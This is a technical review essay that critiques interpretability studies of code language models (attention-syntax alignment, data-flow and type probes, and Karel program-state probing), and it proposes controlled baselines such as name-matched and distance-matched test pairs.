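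Wan, Sui and colleagues (2022), in *What Do They Capture?*, applied this method to syntax. They sampled 5,000 pieces of code and used θ = 0.3, a value from earlier work on protein models. They counted two tokens as related if they had the same parent in the syntax tree, like `for` and `in`, and excluded pairs of adjacent tokens. The best of CodeBERT's 144 heads had a precision of 67.25%, and GraphCodeBERT's best had 59%. Wan and colleagues concluded that attention aligns strongly with syntax.

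They gave no chance level for these percentages, and the chance level depends on file length. If a token has 3 relatives among 19 other tokens, a random link connects it to one of them 16% of the time. With 3 relatives among 199 other tokens, it does so 1.5% of the time. So it's hard to know how impressive 67.25% is without knowing how long the files were.

In another experiment, which did have baselines, they built syntax trees directly from a model's attention weights or hidden states, without training a probe. One baseline, a tree that always branches to the right, got an F1 of 26.36, compared with 45.37 for CodeBERT and 51.34 for GraphCodeBERT. This is better evidence of syntax than the precision of a single head, although both models' scores are the best from many combinations of layer, head and distance measure.

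### The threshold of 0.3

Wan and colleagues left the effect of the threshold to future work. *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn* (Anand, Verma and colleagues, 2024) examined it and found that only 0.08 to 0.22% of attention weights exceeded 0.3 in the five models checked. A token's weights add up to 1, so at most three of them can exceed 0.3, however many relatives the token has in the syntax tree. Recall was therefore very low. The study also found that the heads with the best precision often just attended to the next token, which is nearly always a syntactic relative. That can't fully explain the 67.25%, because Wan and colleagues had excluded neighbouring tokens and found that their best head responded more to content than to position.

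For most heads, a threshold of 0.05 gave the best balance of precision and recall. At that threshold, attention covered 30–40% of syntactic relations and around half of data-flow relations. Anand and colleagues also found that alignment declined in the deepest layers of CodeBERT, where Wan and colleagues had found it strongest.

A threshold of 0.05 isn't neutral either, because Anand and colleagues chose it for its agreement with the syntax tree and then used it for data flow too. Any fixed threshold also treats short and long files differently. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 15 tokens, each gets 0.067 and a threshold of 0.05 links every token to every other, but over 200 tokens each gets only 0.005 and none are linked. Ranking each token's weights and keeping the top few would avoid most of this problem.

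### Keywords and identifiers

Anand and colleagues report that attention links syntactic tokens (keywords, operators and brackets) with one another and identifiers with one another, but does not link the two groups. For example, in `if ignore is None`, a CodeBERT head linked `if` to `is` but not to `ignore`. They argue that this limits how well models can follow a program, because the value of `ignore` determines which branch runs.

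Their evidence is an edit distance, the number of links one would have to add or delete to turn the attention graph into the syntax graph. When they added the links that involve identifiers to the syntax graph, the distance grew by a factor of 1.5 to 2. But some growth is expected. If the syntax graph gains E links, m of which are already in the attention graph, turning one graph into the other takes m fewer deletions and E − m more additions, so the distance changes by E − 2m. With 100 new links, 40 of which are in the attention graph, the distance rises by 20.

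The distance therefore rises whenever attention covers less than half of the new links, and attention covered no more than 40% of syntactic relations in general. The gap between the two groups may well be real, but separate recall figures for each kind of link would be much better evidence. A missing link also does not mean that the information is missing. If `is` attends to `ignore` in one layer and `if` attends to `is` in the next, `if` can receive information about `ignore` without attending to it directly. This is one reason to doubt Anand and colleagues' suggestion that they may have found a fundamental limitation of the transformer architecture.

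### Large weights that carry little

A token's contribution to an attention head's output depends on both its attention weight and its transformed vector. The head transforms each token's vector x into f(x) and sums the results, weighted by attention, so token i receives Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ). A token with a weight of 0.6 and a transformed vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.06. A token with a weight of 0.2 and a transformed vector of length 2 contributes a vector of length 0.4, which is over six times as long.

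In *Naturalness of Attention*, Saad and Sharma (2023) measured both factors in CodeBERT. The markers at the start and end of the input received more attention than any kind of code token but contributed less than identifiers. Saad and Sharma think that attention goes to the markers when a head has nothing relevant to attend to, because the weights must add up to 1.

Saad and Sharma then repeated Wan and colleagues' comparison using the length of each contribution, α‖f(x)‖, in place of the weight. The best head's agreement with the syntax tree rose from 54.8% to 83.4% in layer 2 and from 38.8% to 76.7% in layer 4, though the raw weights did slightly better in a few layers. These gains are difficult to interpret because Saad and Sharma rescaled the contributions to run from 0 to 1 and then reapplied the threshold of 0.3, so the two percentages may be based on very different numbers of links.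 The length of a contribution also doesn't measure its effect on the prediction, since two long vectors can cancel out and later layers can discard what a head adds.

### Probes for data flow

Hidden states combine the output of all attention heads up to a given layer, so probing them doesn't require choosing a head or a threshold. In *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes*, Troshin and Chirkova (2022) gave a linear probe the concatenated hidden states of two tokens from a Java function. The probe classified each pair as "no link", "comes from" or "computed from". In `area = width * height`, `area` is computed from `width`, and a later use of `area` comes from this assignment. Roughly half of the examples were unlinked pairs, drawn at random from tokens of suitable types.

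The probe was wrong on 16.1% of pairs for CodeT5 and 16.7% for PLBART, both encoder-decoder models. It did best on GraphCodeBERT, but Guo, Ren and colleagues (2020) had trained that model to predict missing data-flow links, so this result isn't evidence that models pick up data flow from program text alone.

Troshin and Chirkova also tested scope, the part of a program in which a variable exists. They inserted a print statement at a random place after a variable's declaration, and the probe had to decide whether the variable still existed there. The error was 1.4% for CodeT5 and 4.2% for PLBART. Matching names doesn't help here, because the name occurs earlier whether or not the variable is still in scope. But the farther the print statement is from the declaration, the more likely it is that the variable's block has ended. The only baseline always answered "declared". A baseline that counted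 closing braces would have been much harder to beat.

*Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2022) probed seven models for relations between larger pieces of code, often whole statements. A small neural network had to predict whether one statement uses data from another (data dependence), whether one determines if the other runs (control dependence), and whether one runs straight after the other (control flow). Its predictions were scored with Matthews' correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. CodeBERT scored over 0.6 on both kinds of dependence. All the models did worst on control flow, and the much larger StarCoder and CodeLlama were not much better than the small models.

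Shared names can't easily explain the results for control dependence, since a statement inside an `if` needn't mention any variable from the condition. But the statement tends to come soon after the condition, so distance might explain part of the results.

Ma and colleagues also counted "semantic" heads, which give more total attention to tokens related to a statement than to all the others. For data dependence, 133 of CodeBERT's 144 heads qualified on Java programs, and 1,892 of StarCoder's 1,920 qualified on C and C++ programs. Nearly every head qualified, so the criterion probably doesn't identify heads that specialise in data flow. As described, it compares total attention, so it also favours whichever group has more tokens.

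### When the name gives the link away

In a simple program, one statement can use data from another only if both mention the same variable, so a probe can rule out most unrelated statements by checking for a shared name. Ma and colleagues compare models and layers with each other, but not with a classifier that only checks for shared names. Troshin and Chirkova's baseline predicts the most common answer for each pair of tokens. It can learn that two occurrences of `area` are usually linked, but it has no general rule for matching names it hasn't seen.

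Suppose a test has 1,000 "comes from" links, all between tokens with the same name, and 1,000 random unlinked pairs, 50 of which happen to share a name. A rule that answers "linked" whenever the names match is right on 1,950 of 2,000 pairs, or 97.5%. It is wrong on all 50 unlinked pairs that share a name, which are the pairs that test for more than name matching.

A model can match names without analysing code. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) finds that a general language model has heads that always attend to the previous token, and "duplicate-token" heads whose attention is entirely predictable from the identity of the tokens. A code model with similar duplicate-token heads would show strong attention between two uses of `area` whether or not its value changed between them.

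In causal terms, the treatment T is a data-flow link, the outcome Y is the attention weight or the probe's answer, and the confounder Z is whether the two names match. Z influences T because the language looks variables up by name, and it influences Y because spelling shapes the hidden states. To adjust for Z, researchers can compare linked and unlinked pairs that all have matching names. Programs provide such pairs when they reassign a variable or shadow it, meaning that an inner variable takes over the name of an outer one. Both happen in this function:

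```python
def checkout(price, count):
    total = price * count
    show(total)
    total = total + 5
    def refund(total):
        return total
    return total
```

The parameter of `refund` on line 5 is a separate variable that exists only inside `refund`. The last line therefore returns the value from line 4. Pure string matching links the last `total` to lines 2, 4 and 5 alike. A slightly better rule picks the nearest earlier line that sets the same name:

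| Use of `total` | True source | Nearest line that sets `total` |
|---|---|---|
| Line 3 | Line 2 | Line 2 |
| Line 4, right of `=` | Line 2 | Line 2 |
| Line 6 | Line 5 | Line 5 |
| Line 7 | Line 4 | Line 5 |

The rule also finds the right source for `price` and `count`, so it gets five of the function's six uses right without using scope. A probe could score 83% here in the same way. Guo and colleagues give a similar example with four occurrences of `x`, in which the last takes its value from the second or third but never from the first.

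Troshin and Chirkova replaced the names in each function with `var1`, `var2` and so on, which had little effect on the results for most of their tasks. That shows the probes didn't depend much on meaningful names. But every occurrence of a variable still gets the same placeholder, so name matching works as well as before.

A model that matches variable names has learned a useful part of data flow. A compiler also starts by looking up the name, and in most code the nearest assignment is the right one. But claims that a model represents where values come from need evidence from cases where name matching would give the wrong answer. Ordinary code contains few such cases, so average scores on it provide little of that evidence.

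### Distance between tokens

String matching is little help with "computed from" links, which usually connect variables with different names. Distance is the more obvious clue for these links, because the two variables are often in the same statement with an `=` between them, while random unlinked pairs tend to be much farther apart.

How well token distance predicts data-flow links depends on the length of the function. Suppose a rule labels any two tokens within 20 tokens of each other as linked. In a 200-token function, about 19% of random pairs are that close, so the rule correctly rejects 81%. In a 40-token function, about 75% are that close, so it rejects only 25%. If true links are usually short, the rule will score higher on longer functions, and so will a probe that relies on distance. Studies should therefore match unlinked pairs to linked pairs on distance instead of drawing them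 at random.

### What linear probes can and can't do

Troshin and Chirkova reran their tasks with a three-layer neural network as the probe. It did clearly better than the linear probe on data-flow links and about the same on the other tasks. This may be because models encode data flow in a non-linear way, or because the neural probe itself compares the two names.

A linear probe on two joined hidden states can't by itself tell whether two tokens have the same name, though a network with a hidden layer can. The linear probe computes a score s for the first token, a score t for the second, and adds them. Suppose the hidden states contained only the names, `a` or `b`, and the probe had to give a positive total to matching names and a negative total to different ones. Then s(a) + t(a) and s(b) + t(b) would both be positive, while s(a) + t(b) and s(b) + t(a) would both be negative. This is impossible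 because the first two totals and the last two have the same sum, s(a) + s(b) + t(a) + t(b).

The linear probe's error of about 16% therefore means that either the model did some of the matching itself or the probe uses clues that belong to individual tokens, such as whether a token stands to the left of an `=`. Troshin and Chirkova's results don't show which explanation is correct.

Anand and colleagues argue that earlier studies were wrong to assume linear encoding. They used DirectProbe, which sorts pairs of hidden states into non-overlapping clusters that each contain only one label. If a model needs more clusters than there are labels, they infer that the encoding is non-linear. With three labels for data flow, most models needed four clusters or more. But this is weak evidence of non-linear encoding for five of the seven models whose cluster sizes they list, because those models had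 three clusters of about 1,200 pairs and a fourth containing a single pair.

Needing just three clusters wouldn't be good evidence of linear encoding either. Two joined hidden states from CodeBERT have 1,536 dimensions, enough for a flat boundary to almost always separate two groups of 1,200 points even if their labels are random, unless the points are specially arranged.

Accuracy on held-out pairs is more informative. In the last layer, DirectProbe recognised 72–94% of linked pairs, depending on the model and the kind of link, but only 48–71% of unlinked ones. Name matching would cause such errors whenever unlinked tokens share a name. But unlinked pairs are also more varied, which may make them harder to cluster, and Anand and colleagues don't report how many misclassified pairs had matching names.

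### Attribution to single tokens

A common gradient method of token attribution multiplies a token's embedding by the gradient of the output with respect to that embedding (*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, 2026). Occlusion masks the token and measures how the output changes. Rationale methods look for a small set of tokens that is enough to preserve the prediction. Anand and colleagues cite studies of code models that shrank programs in this way and found that the surviving tokens were largely the ones with high attention. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of actual interventions, and argues that gradient methods fail this test because they measure sensitivity to tiny changes. Pramanik (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, similarly objects that linear approximations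 miss much of what happens when a model generates text. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, made attention more useful by measuring the effects of removing tokens and using them to learn how much each head's weights should count. Their method performed about as well as methods that need many removals for every prediction.

Even a perfectly faithful attribution wouldn't settle whether a model follows data flow. Masking the `total` assigned on line 4 of `checkout` removes both the source of the returned value and a copy of its name, so a high score for that token could reflect either data flow or name matching. Comparing its score with that of the `total` on line 5 would be more useful, because the line 5 token has the same name and is closer but has no effect on the returned value.

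*Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) steers Qwen2.5-Coder's attention, rather than only measuring it, while the model predicts the output of obfuscated programs. It finds that successful reasoning is associated with stronger attention to code in a smaller set of late heads. But it measures attention to the code as a whole, relative to the instructions, so this measure can't show whether the model attended to the right assignment.

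### A test set that separates names from values

A good test set would consist of pairs of programs that differ in their data flow but in as little else as possible. The language C makes this fairly easy, because a declaration inside braces creates a new variable that disappears at the closing brace. Here is one such pair:

```c
int fee(int price, int spare) {
    int total = price;
    { int spare = 1; total = 0; }
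    return total;
}

int fee(int price, int spare) {
    int total = price;
    { int total = 1; spare = 0; }
    return total;
}
```

In the first version, line 3 overwrites `total`, so the function returns 0. In the second, line 3 creates a new `total` and leaves the original unchanged, so the function returns `price`. A correct probe would predict that the `total` on line 4 gets its value from line 2 in the second version but not in the first.

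Both versions contain the same tokens in a different order, so they have the same length and word counts. The two tokens in question also have the same name and are the same distance apart in both versions. A rule based on any of these features therefore gives the same answer for both versions. A rule that picks the nearest line that sets `total` does too, because that is line 3 in both. If a probe gets credit only when it answers both versions correctly, all of these rules score zero and random guessing scores 25%.

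One positional clue remains, because the `total` on line 3 comes four tokens later in the first version than in the second. Swapping the two statements on line 3 in half of the pairs would make this clue mislead as often as it helps. A probe could also learn the rule that `int total` on line 3 means "yes". The test should therefore include other ways of reusing a name, such as loop variables, function parameters and nested functions, and keep some of them out of the probe's training data.

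The same pairs can be used to test attention. If a head follows data flow, the weight from the last `total` to the one on line 2 should be higher in the second version than in the first. Averaging this difference over both orders of the statements largely cancels a head's general preference for matching names or nearby tokens, and the comparison requires no threshold. Showing that the model uses the link to predict anything would still require interventions such as activation patching.

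Probe results also depend on which hidden states the probe reads. Many code models process text from left to right, so the hidden state of the `total` on line 2 can't contain anything about line 3. The probe has to read the last `total` or a later token. Vasson and colleagues found a large effect of this kind when they tested whether probes for variable roles could tell an original program from one edited to remove the role. Accuracy was 0.495 to 0.594 at the variable itself, where chance is 0.5, and 0.790 to 0.915 at the end of the statement. Reading only the variable's own token would have wrongly suggested that the models' hidden states barely reflected the edit.

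## Types decoded from hidden states in Java and Python

A copied `int` may explain North and colleagues' results, and ruling that out requires programs without type declarations. In *TypeProbe*, Gorgone and Carcassi (2026) generated Java and Python programs with random names, including one set without type annotations, and trained linear probes to predict types from the hidden states of two code models. They conclude that the models have type representations that work across languages and "emerge even from untyped code".

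### Two functions and a gap

The dataset has three sets of 90,000 programs: Java, Python with type annotations, and Python without them. All three implement the same underlying programs. Each program defines two functions, assigns a value to a variable and passes the variable to one of the functions, but the function's name breaks off after `f_`. Here is an untyped example modelled on the paper's illustration, with `?` for the gap:

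```python
def f_a(k):
    return k + 1
def f_b(q):
    return len(q)
w = 30328
m = f_?(w)
```

The missing letter is `a`, because `len` doesn't accept an integer. The two functions always take different types, so the argument's type is supposed to determine the choice. The eight types are strings, booleans, integers, floats and lists of each. The Java version declares its types, so its last two lines would start with `int w` and `int m`.

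The models are SantaCoder (1.1 billion parameters, 24 layers) and CodeLlama (7 billion, 32 layers), which can both fill gaps in code. *SantaCoder* (Ben Allal, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes how the developers cut training files into three parts, moved the middle part to the end and put a special marker token in front of each part. At the last marker, the model has processed the code on both sides of the gap, and the next token it predicts belongs in the gap. Gorgone and Carcassi trained separate probes on the hidden state at this marker to predict the right function, the type of the argument (`w`) and the type of the result (`m`).

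Probing at the marker has a big advantage because the token is the same in every program, so a probe can't infer the type from its spelling the way it can infer the node type of `return`. Any type information a probe finds there must have come from elsewhere in the program through attention.

### Random names

Gorgone and Carcassi drew names at random, which removes the programmer's intention as a confounder, so they didn't have to adjust for names afterwards. They also drew the literals (values written out in the code, like `30328`) at random. They drew names and literals separately for each set, so a probe trained on Java can't succeed on Python by recognising the same names or values.

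Generating new programs also avoids testing models on programs they saw in training. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) raises this problem for type inference in Java, where a commonly used set of test snippets has been on GitHub since 2017.

Another approach is to rename existing code. In *Evaluating Program Semantics Reasoning with Type Inference in System F*, He, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked models for the type signatures of 188 functions from the standard library of Haskell, a language with strict types. They replaced every name, including type names like `Int`, with a letter and a number. The accuracy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the early-2025 models they tested, fell from 90.42% to 55.85%. Some of the drop may come from memory, because models have probably seen these library functions many times and renaming makes a memorised signature harder to recall.

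Training on code doesn't reliably reduce this dependence on names. In the same study, the code model Codestral did slightly better than its base model on the original programs (63.30% against 61.17%) and much worse on the renamed ones (11.17% against 19.68%). DeepSeek's code models improved on both sets of programs.

### The main results

Gorgone and Carcassi report selectivity, multiplied by 100. Each cell below gives CodeLlama's score first and SantaCoder's second.

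| Probe trained on → tested on | Function | Argument type | Result type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java → Java | 50 / 47 | 87 / 87 | 91 / 83 |
| Annotated Python → annotated Python | 47 / 43 | 86 / 86 | 83 / 79 |
| Untyped Python → untyped Python | 12 / 4 | 84 / 85 | 44 / 40 |
| Java → annotated Python | 42 / 38 | 77 / 68 | 45 / 70 |
| Java → untyped Python | 4 / 1 | 73 / 64 | 4 / 15 |
| Annotated Python → Java | 47 / 44 | 61 / 48 | 84 / 77 |
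| Annotated Python → untyped Python | 7 / 2 | 82 / 73 | 20 / 17 |
| Untyped Python → Java | 29 / 16 | 47 / 73 | 45 / 53 |
| Untyped Python → annotated Python | 29 / 25 | 83 / 86 | 74 / 54 |

The control probes scored about what guessing would, so adding 50 to a function score or 12.5 to a type score gives the approximate accuracy. In untyped Python, the probes were right about 97% of the time on argument types, 53 to 57% on result types and 54 to 62% on the function, where a coin toss gets 50%. (CodeLlama's 91 in Java is above the maximum of 87.5 that the paper gives for types. It is only possible if the control probe scored 9% or less there, somewhat below chance.)

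### A control with nothing to memorise

Hewitt and Liang gave each word a fixed random label, but Gorgone and Carcassi drew a new one for every example. A probe might memorise the labels of the training programs, but the test programs' labels are drawn afresh, so no probe of any size can predict them better than chance. Selectivity in this study is therefore accuracy minus chance, which is a poor measure of how much the probe can memorise.

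They call their version a reasonable approximation because the names and literals are random. The original control wouldn't have worked here either, since every program has the same marker and would have received the same label. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best solution to the original task is "a pure memorizer", which needs words that recur. Random names and literals rarely recur, so memorisation is probably not the main worry. A simple rule that works on every new program is a more serious rival explanation, and random labels can't detect one. Better baselines would be a classifier that sees only the literal and the same probe on a model with random weights, but they report neither.

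### Literals that show their type

A simple rule for finding the argument's type is to look at its literal. Strings have quotation marks, lists have brackets, floats have a decimal point, and booleans are one of two words. In the example, `30328` is plainly an integer, even though the name `w` is meaningless.

It is tempting to call the literal's form a confounder, but in this dataset it is a mediator. The generator picks a type, the type determines what the literal looks like, and the literal influences the hidden states (type → literal → hidden state). Adjusting for form would leave nothing to measure, because all the quoted literals are strings. Python also defines the type of a literal by its form, so a model that treats unquoted digits without a decimal point as an integer has learned a genuine rule of the type system. I would count that as type knowledge, but of a very elementary kind.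 Showing more than that requires programs in which the literal's form and the variable's type disagree:

| Assignment | Type of `w` | Type that the literal suggests |
|---|---|---|
| `w = str(30328)` | string | integer |
| `w = len("30328")` | integer | string |
| `w = 7 / 2` | float | integer |
| `w = [3, 5][0]` | integer | list of integers |

A detector for digits, quotation marks and brackets would get all four wrong.

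The transfer results help a little. Argument-type probes trained on Java scored 73 for CodeLlama and 64 for SantaCoder on untyped Python. Untyped Python has no type declarations, so these scores can't come from a copied `int`, which might explain North and colleagues' results. But numbers and strings look the same in both languages, so a probe that only detects literals would transfer too. Lists are a better test because they are written differently, as `Arrays.asList("a", "b")` in Java and `["a", "b"]` in Python. Half of the eight types are lists. If lists also make up half of the examples, a probe that got every other type right would still need to get at least 71% of the lists right for CodeLlama and 53% for SantaCoder to reach these scores. Guessing among the four list types would give 25%. So the probes don't depend on square brackets alone, though commas and quoted elements appear in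 both languages and may still help.

The phrase "even from untyped code" describes only the programs used to train the probe. SantaCoder itself trained on Python, JavaScript and Java, and Ben Allal and colleagues list 110 of its 268 gigabytes of training data as Java, where type declarations are common. The study therefore can't show that a model trained only on untyped code would develop the same representations.

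### Result types without applying a function

In Java and annotated Python, the result's type stands just before the gap, so a probe could score 79 to 91 by reading a copy of it. Only untyped Python requires the model to infer the type. Gorgone and Carcassi describe this as a simple inferential step, in which the model finds the function that accepts the argument and then takes its return type.

A probe can reach the same accuracy without that step. Suppose the hidden state contains the return types of both functions but nothing about which one the program calls. The probe can pick one of the two return types at random. If the two functions' return types are independent and all eight types are equally likely, the types match one time in eight, and then the guess is always right. Otherwise it is right half the time:

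1/8 + 7/8 × 1/2 = 56.25%

If the two return types always differ, the figure is 50%. The actual accuracies were about 56.5% for CodeLlama and 52.5% for SantaCoder. A linear probe can do this easily by giving each type a point for every function that returns it. These results are therefore not good evidence that the models apply the function to its argument. They suggest that the models infer something about return types from the function bodies, for instance that `len(q)` is an integer.

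The transfer results support the same conclusion. Probes trained on either typed set scored 4 to 20 on result types in untyped Python, but 64 to 82 on argument types, where they can still use the literal. Transfer in the opposite direction is more favourable to Gorgone and Carcassi. CodeLlama's result-type probe trained on untyped Python scored 74 on annotated Python, far above its 44 on untyped programs. It could detect the types that annotations supply despite having seen no annotations in training. This may be the study's best evidence that the model represents inferred and declared types similarly.

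A decodable argument type is not always enough to choose the right function. In untyped Python, the argument's type was almost perfectly decodable, but the right function was barely decodable. Choosing the function also requires knowing which type each function accepts, which in an untyped program can be inferred only from what the function's body does with its parameter. In Java, the right function was almost perfectly decodable, but the model can match the word `int` in the variable's declaration with `int` in the function's signature, much as it can match variable names without following data flow.

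The programs might also partly explain the low scores. A body like `k + 1` accepts a float as well as an integer, so some untyped programs may not have a single right answer. Gorgone and Carcassi don't report how often a type checker could pick the function in the untyped set, or how often the models filled the gap correctly. Without those two numbers, it's hard to tell whether the low scores come from the programs, the models or the probes.

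*How language models understand nullability*, from dmodel, reports a similar pattern. It uses 15 small programs to test whether models know that a variable might hold no value. Models learned to handle this within a local scope before they could follow it across a program.

### Names that contradict the types

In another test, Gorgone and Carcassi named every variable after a wrong type, such as `var_str` for an integer, and gave functions names that contradict their return types. Argument-type scores in untyped Python fell from 84 to 61 for CodeLlama and from 85 to 76 for SantaCoder. For probes trained on Java and tested on annotated Python, scores fell from 77 to 36 for CodeLlama and from 68 to 51 for SantaCoder, although the code included the correct types.

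The paper doesn't make it entirely clear whether the probes trained only on programs with random names. If they did, they could not have learned to rely on names, and the drop would mean that a misleading name changes the model's hidden states in ways that make types harder for the probes to decode.

With misleading names in untyped Python, SantaCoder's probe mainly mistook integers for floats, CodeLlama's more often mistook floats for integers, and both confused list types with each other more than before. The probes still identified strings fairly well. The misleading types were drawn evenly from the seven wrong ones, so a probe that simply predicted the type in the name would have spread its errors evenly too. Misleading names therefore seem to lead probes to confuse similar types more than to predict the type in the name.

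Misleading names may also do harm by changing how the tokenizer splits the code. *TokDrift* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) changed spacing and naming style in ways that affect a program's tokens but not what it does. In one example, adding a space after the dot in `.factorial` led a model to correctly translate a program it had previously translated incorrectly. Such changes flipped Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's answers between right and wrong 6.09% of the time on average, and up to 60% of the time for one kind of change. No change lowered average accuracy over the nine models by more than 2.9 points, because flips in opposite directions largely cancelled out. To separate the effect of tokenization from that of the type word in *TypeProbe*, one could add names with the same form but no type in them, like `var_green`. If those did as much harm as `var_str`, the type word wouldn't be the cause.

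### A marker in four pieces

After reviewers raised tokenisation as a possible confounder, Gorgone and Carcassi found that their CodeLlama setup had wrongly split the gap-filling marker into four ordinary tokens. Rozière, Gehring and colleagues (2023), in *Code Llama*, had added the markers to the tokenizer as single tokens and trained the model to fill gaps with them. Split into four, the marker was unfamiliar text, so CodeLlama was much less likely to start filling the gap there, and the probe was reading the hidden state of only a fragment of the marker.

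Correcting CodeLlama's broken marker improved its probe accuracy, and all the published numbers come from the corrected setup. The fault had made CodeLlama look worse, so it couldn't have created a false impression of learning by itself. But it could easily have created a false difference between models, because only CodeLlama's marker was broken. Checking that each model fills the gaps sensibly would probably have exposed the fault before any probing.

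### Which claims the study supports

The study provides strong evidence that argument types are decodable, because a linear probe recovers them from both models on new programs with random names. Result types are partly decodable in untyped Python.

The evidence that the models compute these types is weaker. The models move information about the argument to the marker, but that information may be only what the argument's literal looks like. For result types, knowing what both functions return is enough to explain the scores.

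Whether the models use the types is untested, and Gorgone and Carcassi suggest activation patching as a next step. *From Brewing into Resolution* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason not to assume that they do. The study tested Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on short programs whose answer is a single digit. At each layer, the researchers trained a probe for the answer. They also copied the hidden state into a prompt that contained the question but not the code, and let the remaining layers finish. Where both methods eventually succeeded, the probe could read the answer on average 10.7 layers earlier, over a third of the model's depth. The second method is strict, because later layers can normally still attend to the code. But argument types in *TypeProbe* were easiest to read around the middle of both models, where a gap of that size would matter.

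The study also can't establish that the models use types when surface cues are absent. Random names remove one cue, but the literals remain, and the models' choice of function falls close to chance in the programs that have no type words to match. A direct test would be to change the argument's type in the hidden state at the marker, without changing the code, and check whether the model switches from `f_a` to `f_b`. *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering* intervenes on hidden states in a related way and reports a type-prediction mechanism shared by Python and TypeScript.

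## Program state in models trained on grid-world programs

A literal can reveal a variable's type, but a program's text rarely shows what its variables hold partway through a run. A model that represents those intermediate states after training only on text must have learned something about what programs do. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, report such representations in a model they trained from scratch on a tiny programming language. They generated all the training text themselves, so they knew it omitted the intermediate states and could calculate each one.

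### A robot on a grid

The language is a simplified version of Karel, which Stanford developed in the 1970s to teach programming. A robot stands on an 8-by-8 grid with obstacles and markers. `move` advances it one square unless an obstacle is in the way, `turnRight` and `turnLeft` rotate it, and `putMarker` and `pickMarker` add and remove a marker on its square. There are no loops or conditions, so each command produces exactly one new state.

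Jin and Rinard generated 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 commands and ran each on five random grids. Each training text consists of the five starting grids and five final grids, followed by the program. They trained a 350-million-parameter transformer to predict the next token. Given five new pairs of grids, the trained model wrote a program that worked for all of them 92.4% of the time.

As the model wrote each program, the researchers recorded its hidden states, averaged over the layers, and ran the unfinished program to see where the robot was. They then used probes to predict the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle. The geometric mean of the three accuracies reached 63.2% for a linear probe, 79.1% for a probe with one hidden layer, and 82.3% for a probe with two.

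Over the second half of training, the linear probe's score and the share of correct programs rose together (R² = 0.904). This is weak evidence that the model uses the states to write programs, because training time is a confounder, and both numbers could rise simply as training goes on. Raw scores can also be high when the model has learned almost nothing. About a fifth of the way through training, the model answered every request with nine `pickMarker` commands, which never move the robot and so make its state very easy to predict.

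### Did the model or the probe work it out?

The hidden states might contain only the starting grid and a list of the commands so far, which Jin and Rinard call a syntactic record. The probe trains on the correct program states, so the probe itself could learn that `turnRight` means a clockwise turn and then apply the listed commands in order. Hewitt and Liang's control task can't rule this out, because random labels don't reveal whether a probe has learned a rule.

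Jin and Rinard's solution is to change what the commands mean. They keep the programs and the hidden states, rerun the programs under the new meanings to get new labels, and train a new probe on those labels. The new probe should be about as accurate as the original if the hidden states only list the commands, but less accurate if they contain the robot's actual position.

The example program is `turnRight`, `move`, `turnLeft`, and the robot starts at (0, 0) facing north with no obstacles nearby. In the last column below, `turnRight` turns the robot left, `move` turns it right and `turnLeft` moves it forward.

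| After | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | Three commands permuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| `turnRight` | (0, 0), east | (0, 0), west | (0, 0), west |
| `move` | (1, 0), east | (−1, 0), west | (0, 0), north |
| `turnLeft` | (1, 0), north | (−1, 0), north | (0, 1), north |

Swapping left and right produces mirror images of the original states. A probe that can decode the original state only has to reflect it, so accuracy should barely fall even if the model alone computes the original state.

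The permutation is a much better test. Under the original meanings, two `turnRight` commands and two `turnLeft` commands both leave the robot at (0, 0) facing south. Under the permuted meanings, two `turnRight` commands still do, but two `turnLeft` commands move the robot two squares north. Hidden states that contained only the original outcome would be identical for both pairs, so no probe could correctly predict the permuted outcome of both.

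### Flaws in the first version

The 2023 study used the left-right swap and a more drastic change that reassigned all five commands. These are the scores for the current state:

| Probe | Original | Left and right swapped | All five reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe did worse under the new meanings, and Jin and Rinard concluded that a syntactic record couldn't fully explain the results. A year later, in *Latent Causal Probing* (2024), they pointed out two flaws in this experiment. The marker commands didn't originally affect the robot's position or direction, but they did after the drastic change. This made the new labels harder to work out, so accuracy could have dropped even if the hidden states contained only a syntactic record.

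The other flaw is that the prompt includes the final grids, which Jin and Rinard calculated using the original meanings. If the model just copies the robot's final position into its hidden states, that helps a probe predict the original states near the end of the program more than it helps with the new ones. A gap then appears even though the model hasn't executed anything.

We can check how much the final grids mattered using an appendix to the 2023 paper, where Jin and Rinard replaced them with empty grids and had the model read the original programs. Probes then did best on the state one command back. For that state, the left-right swap lowered their scores by only 0.1 to 0.7 points, while reassigning all five commands lowered them by 4.8 to 15.1. The larger gap came from an unfair comparison, because only the swap gives labels as hard as the originals. The small gap isn't evidence against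 learning either, because the swapped labels are mirror images of the originals. I think the 2023 experiments leave the question open.

### The causal graph

*Latent Causal Probing* treats the problem as one of mediation. The meanings of the commands, M, influence a probe's measured accuracy along three paths:

```
     ┌─> training text ─> model ─> hidden states ──┐
     │                                             │
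M ───┼─> labels for training the probe ─> probe ───┼─> accuracy
     │                                             │
     └─> labels for testing the probe ─────────────┘
```

(The probe also trains on the hidden states, so a full graph has an arrow from them to the probe.) Only the top path reflects what the model learned. To isolate it, we would intervene on the training text, generating it under other meanings M′ while the probe's labels still follow M. Let acc(A, B) be the accuracy when the model's training text follows A and the probe's labels follow B. The effect of interest is then

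effect = acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M)

The second term requires training another language model, which is very expensive for large ones. Relabelling keeps the original model and changes the probe's labels instead:

gap = acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′)

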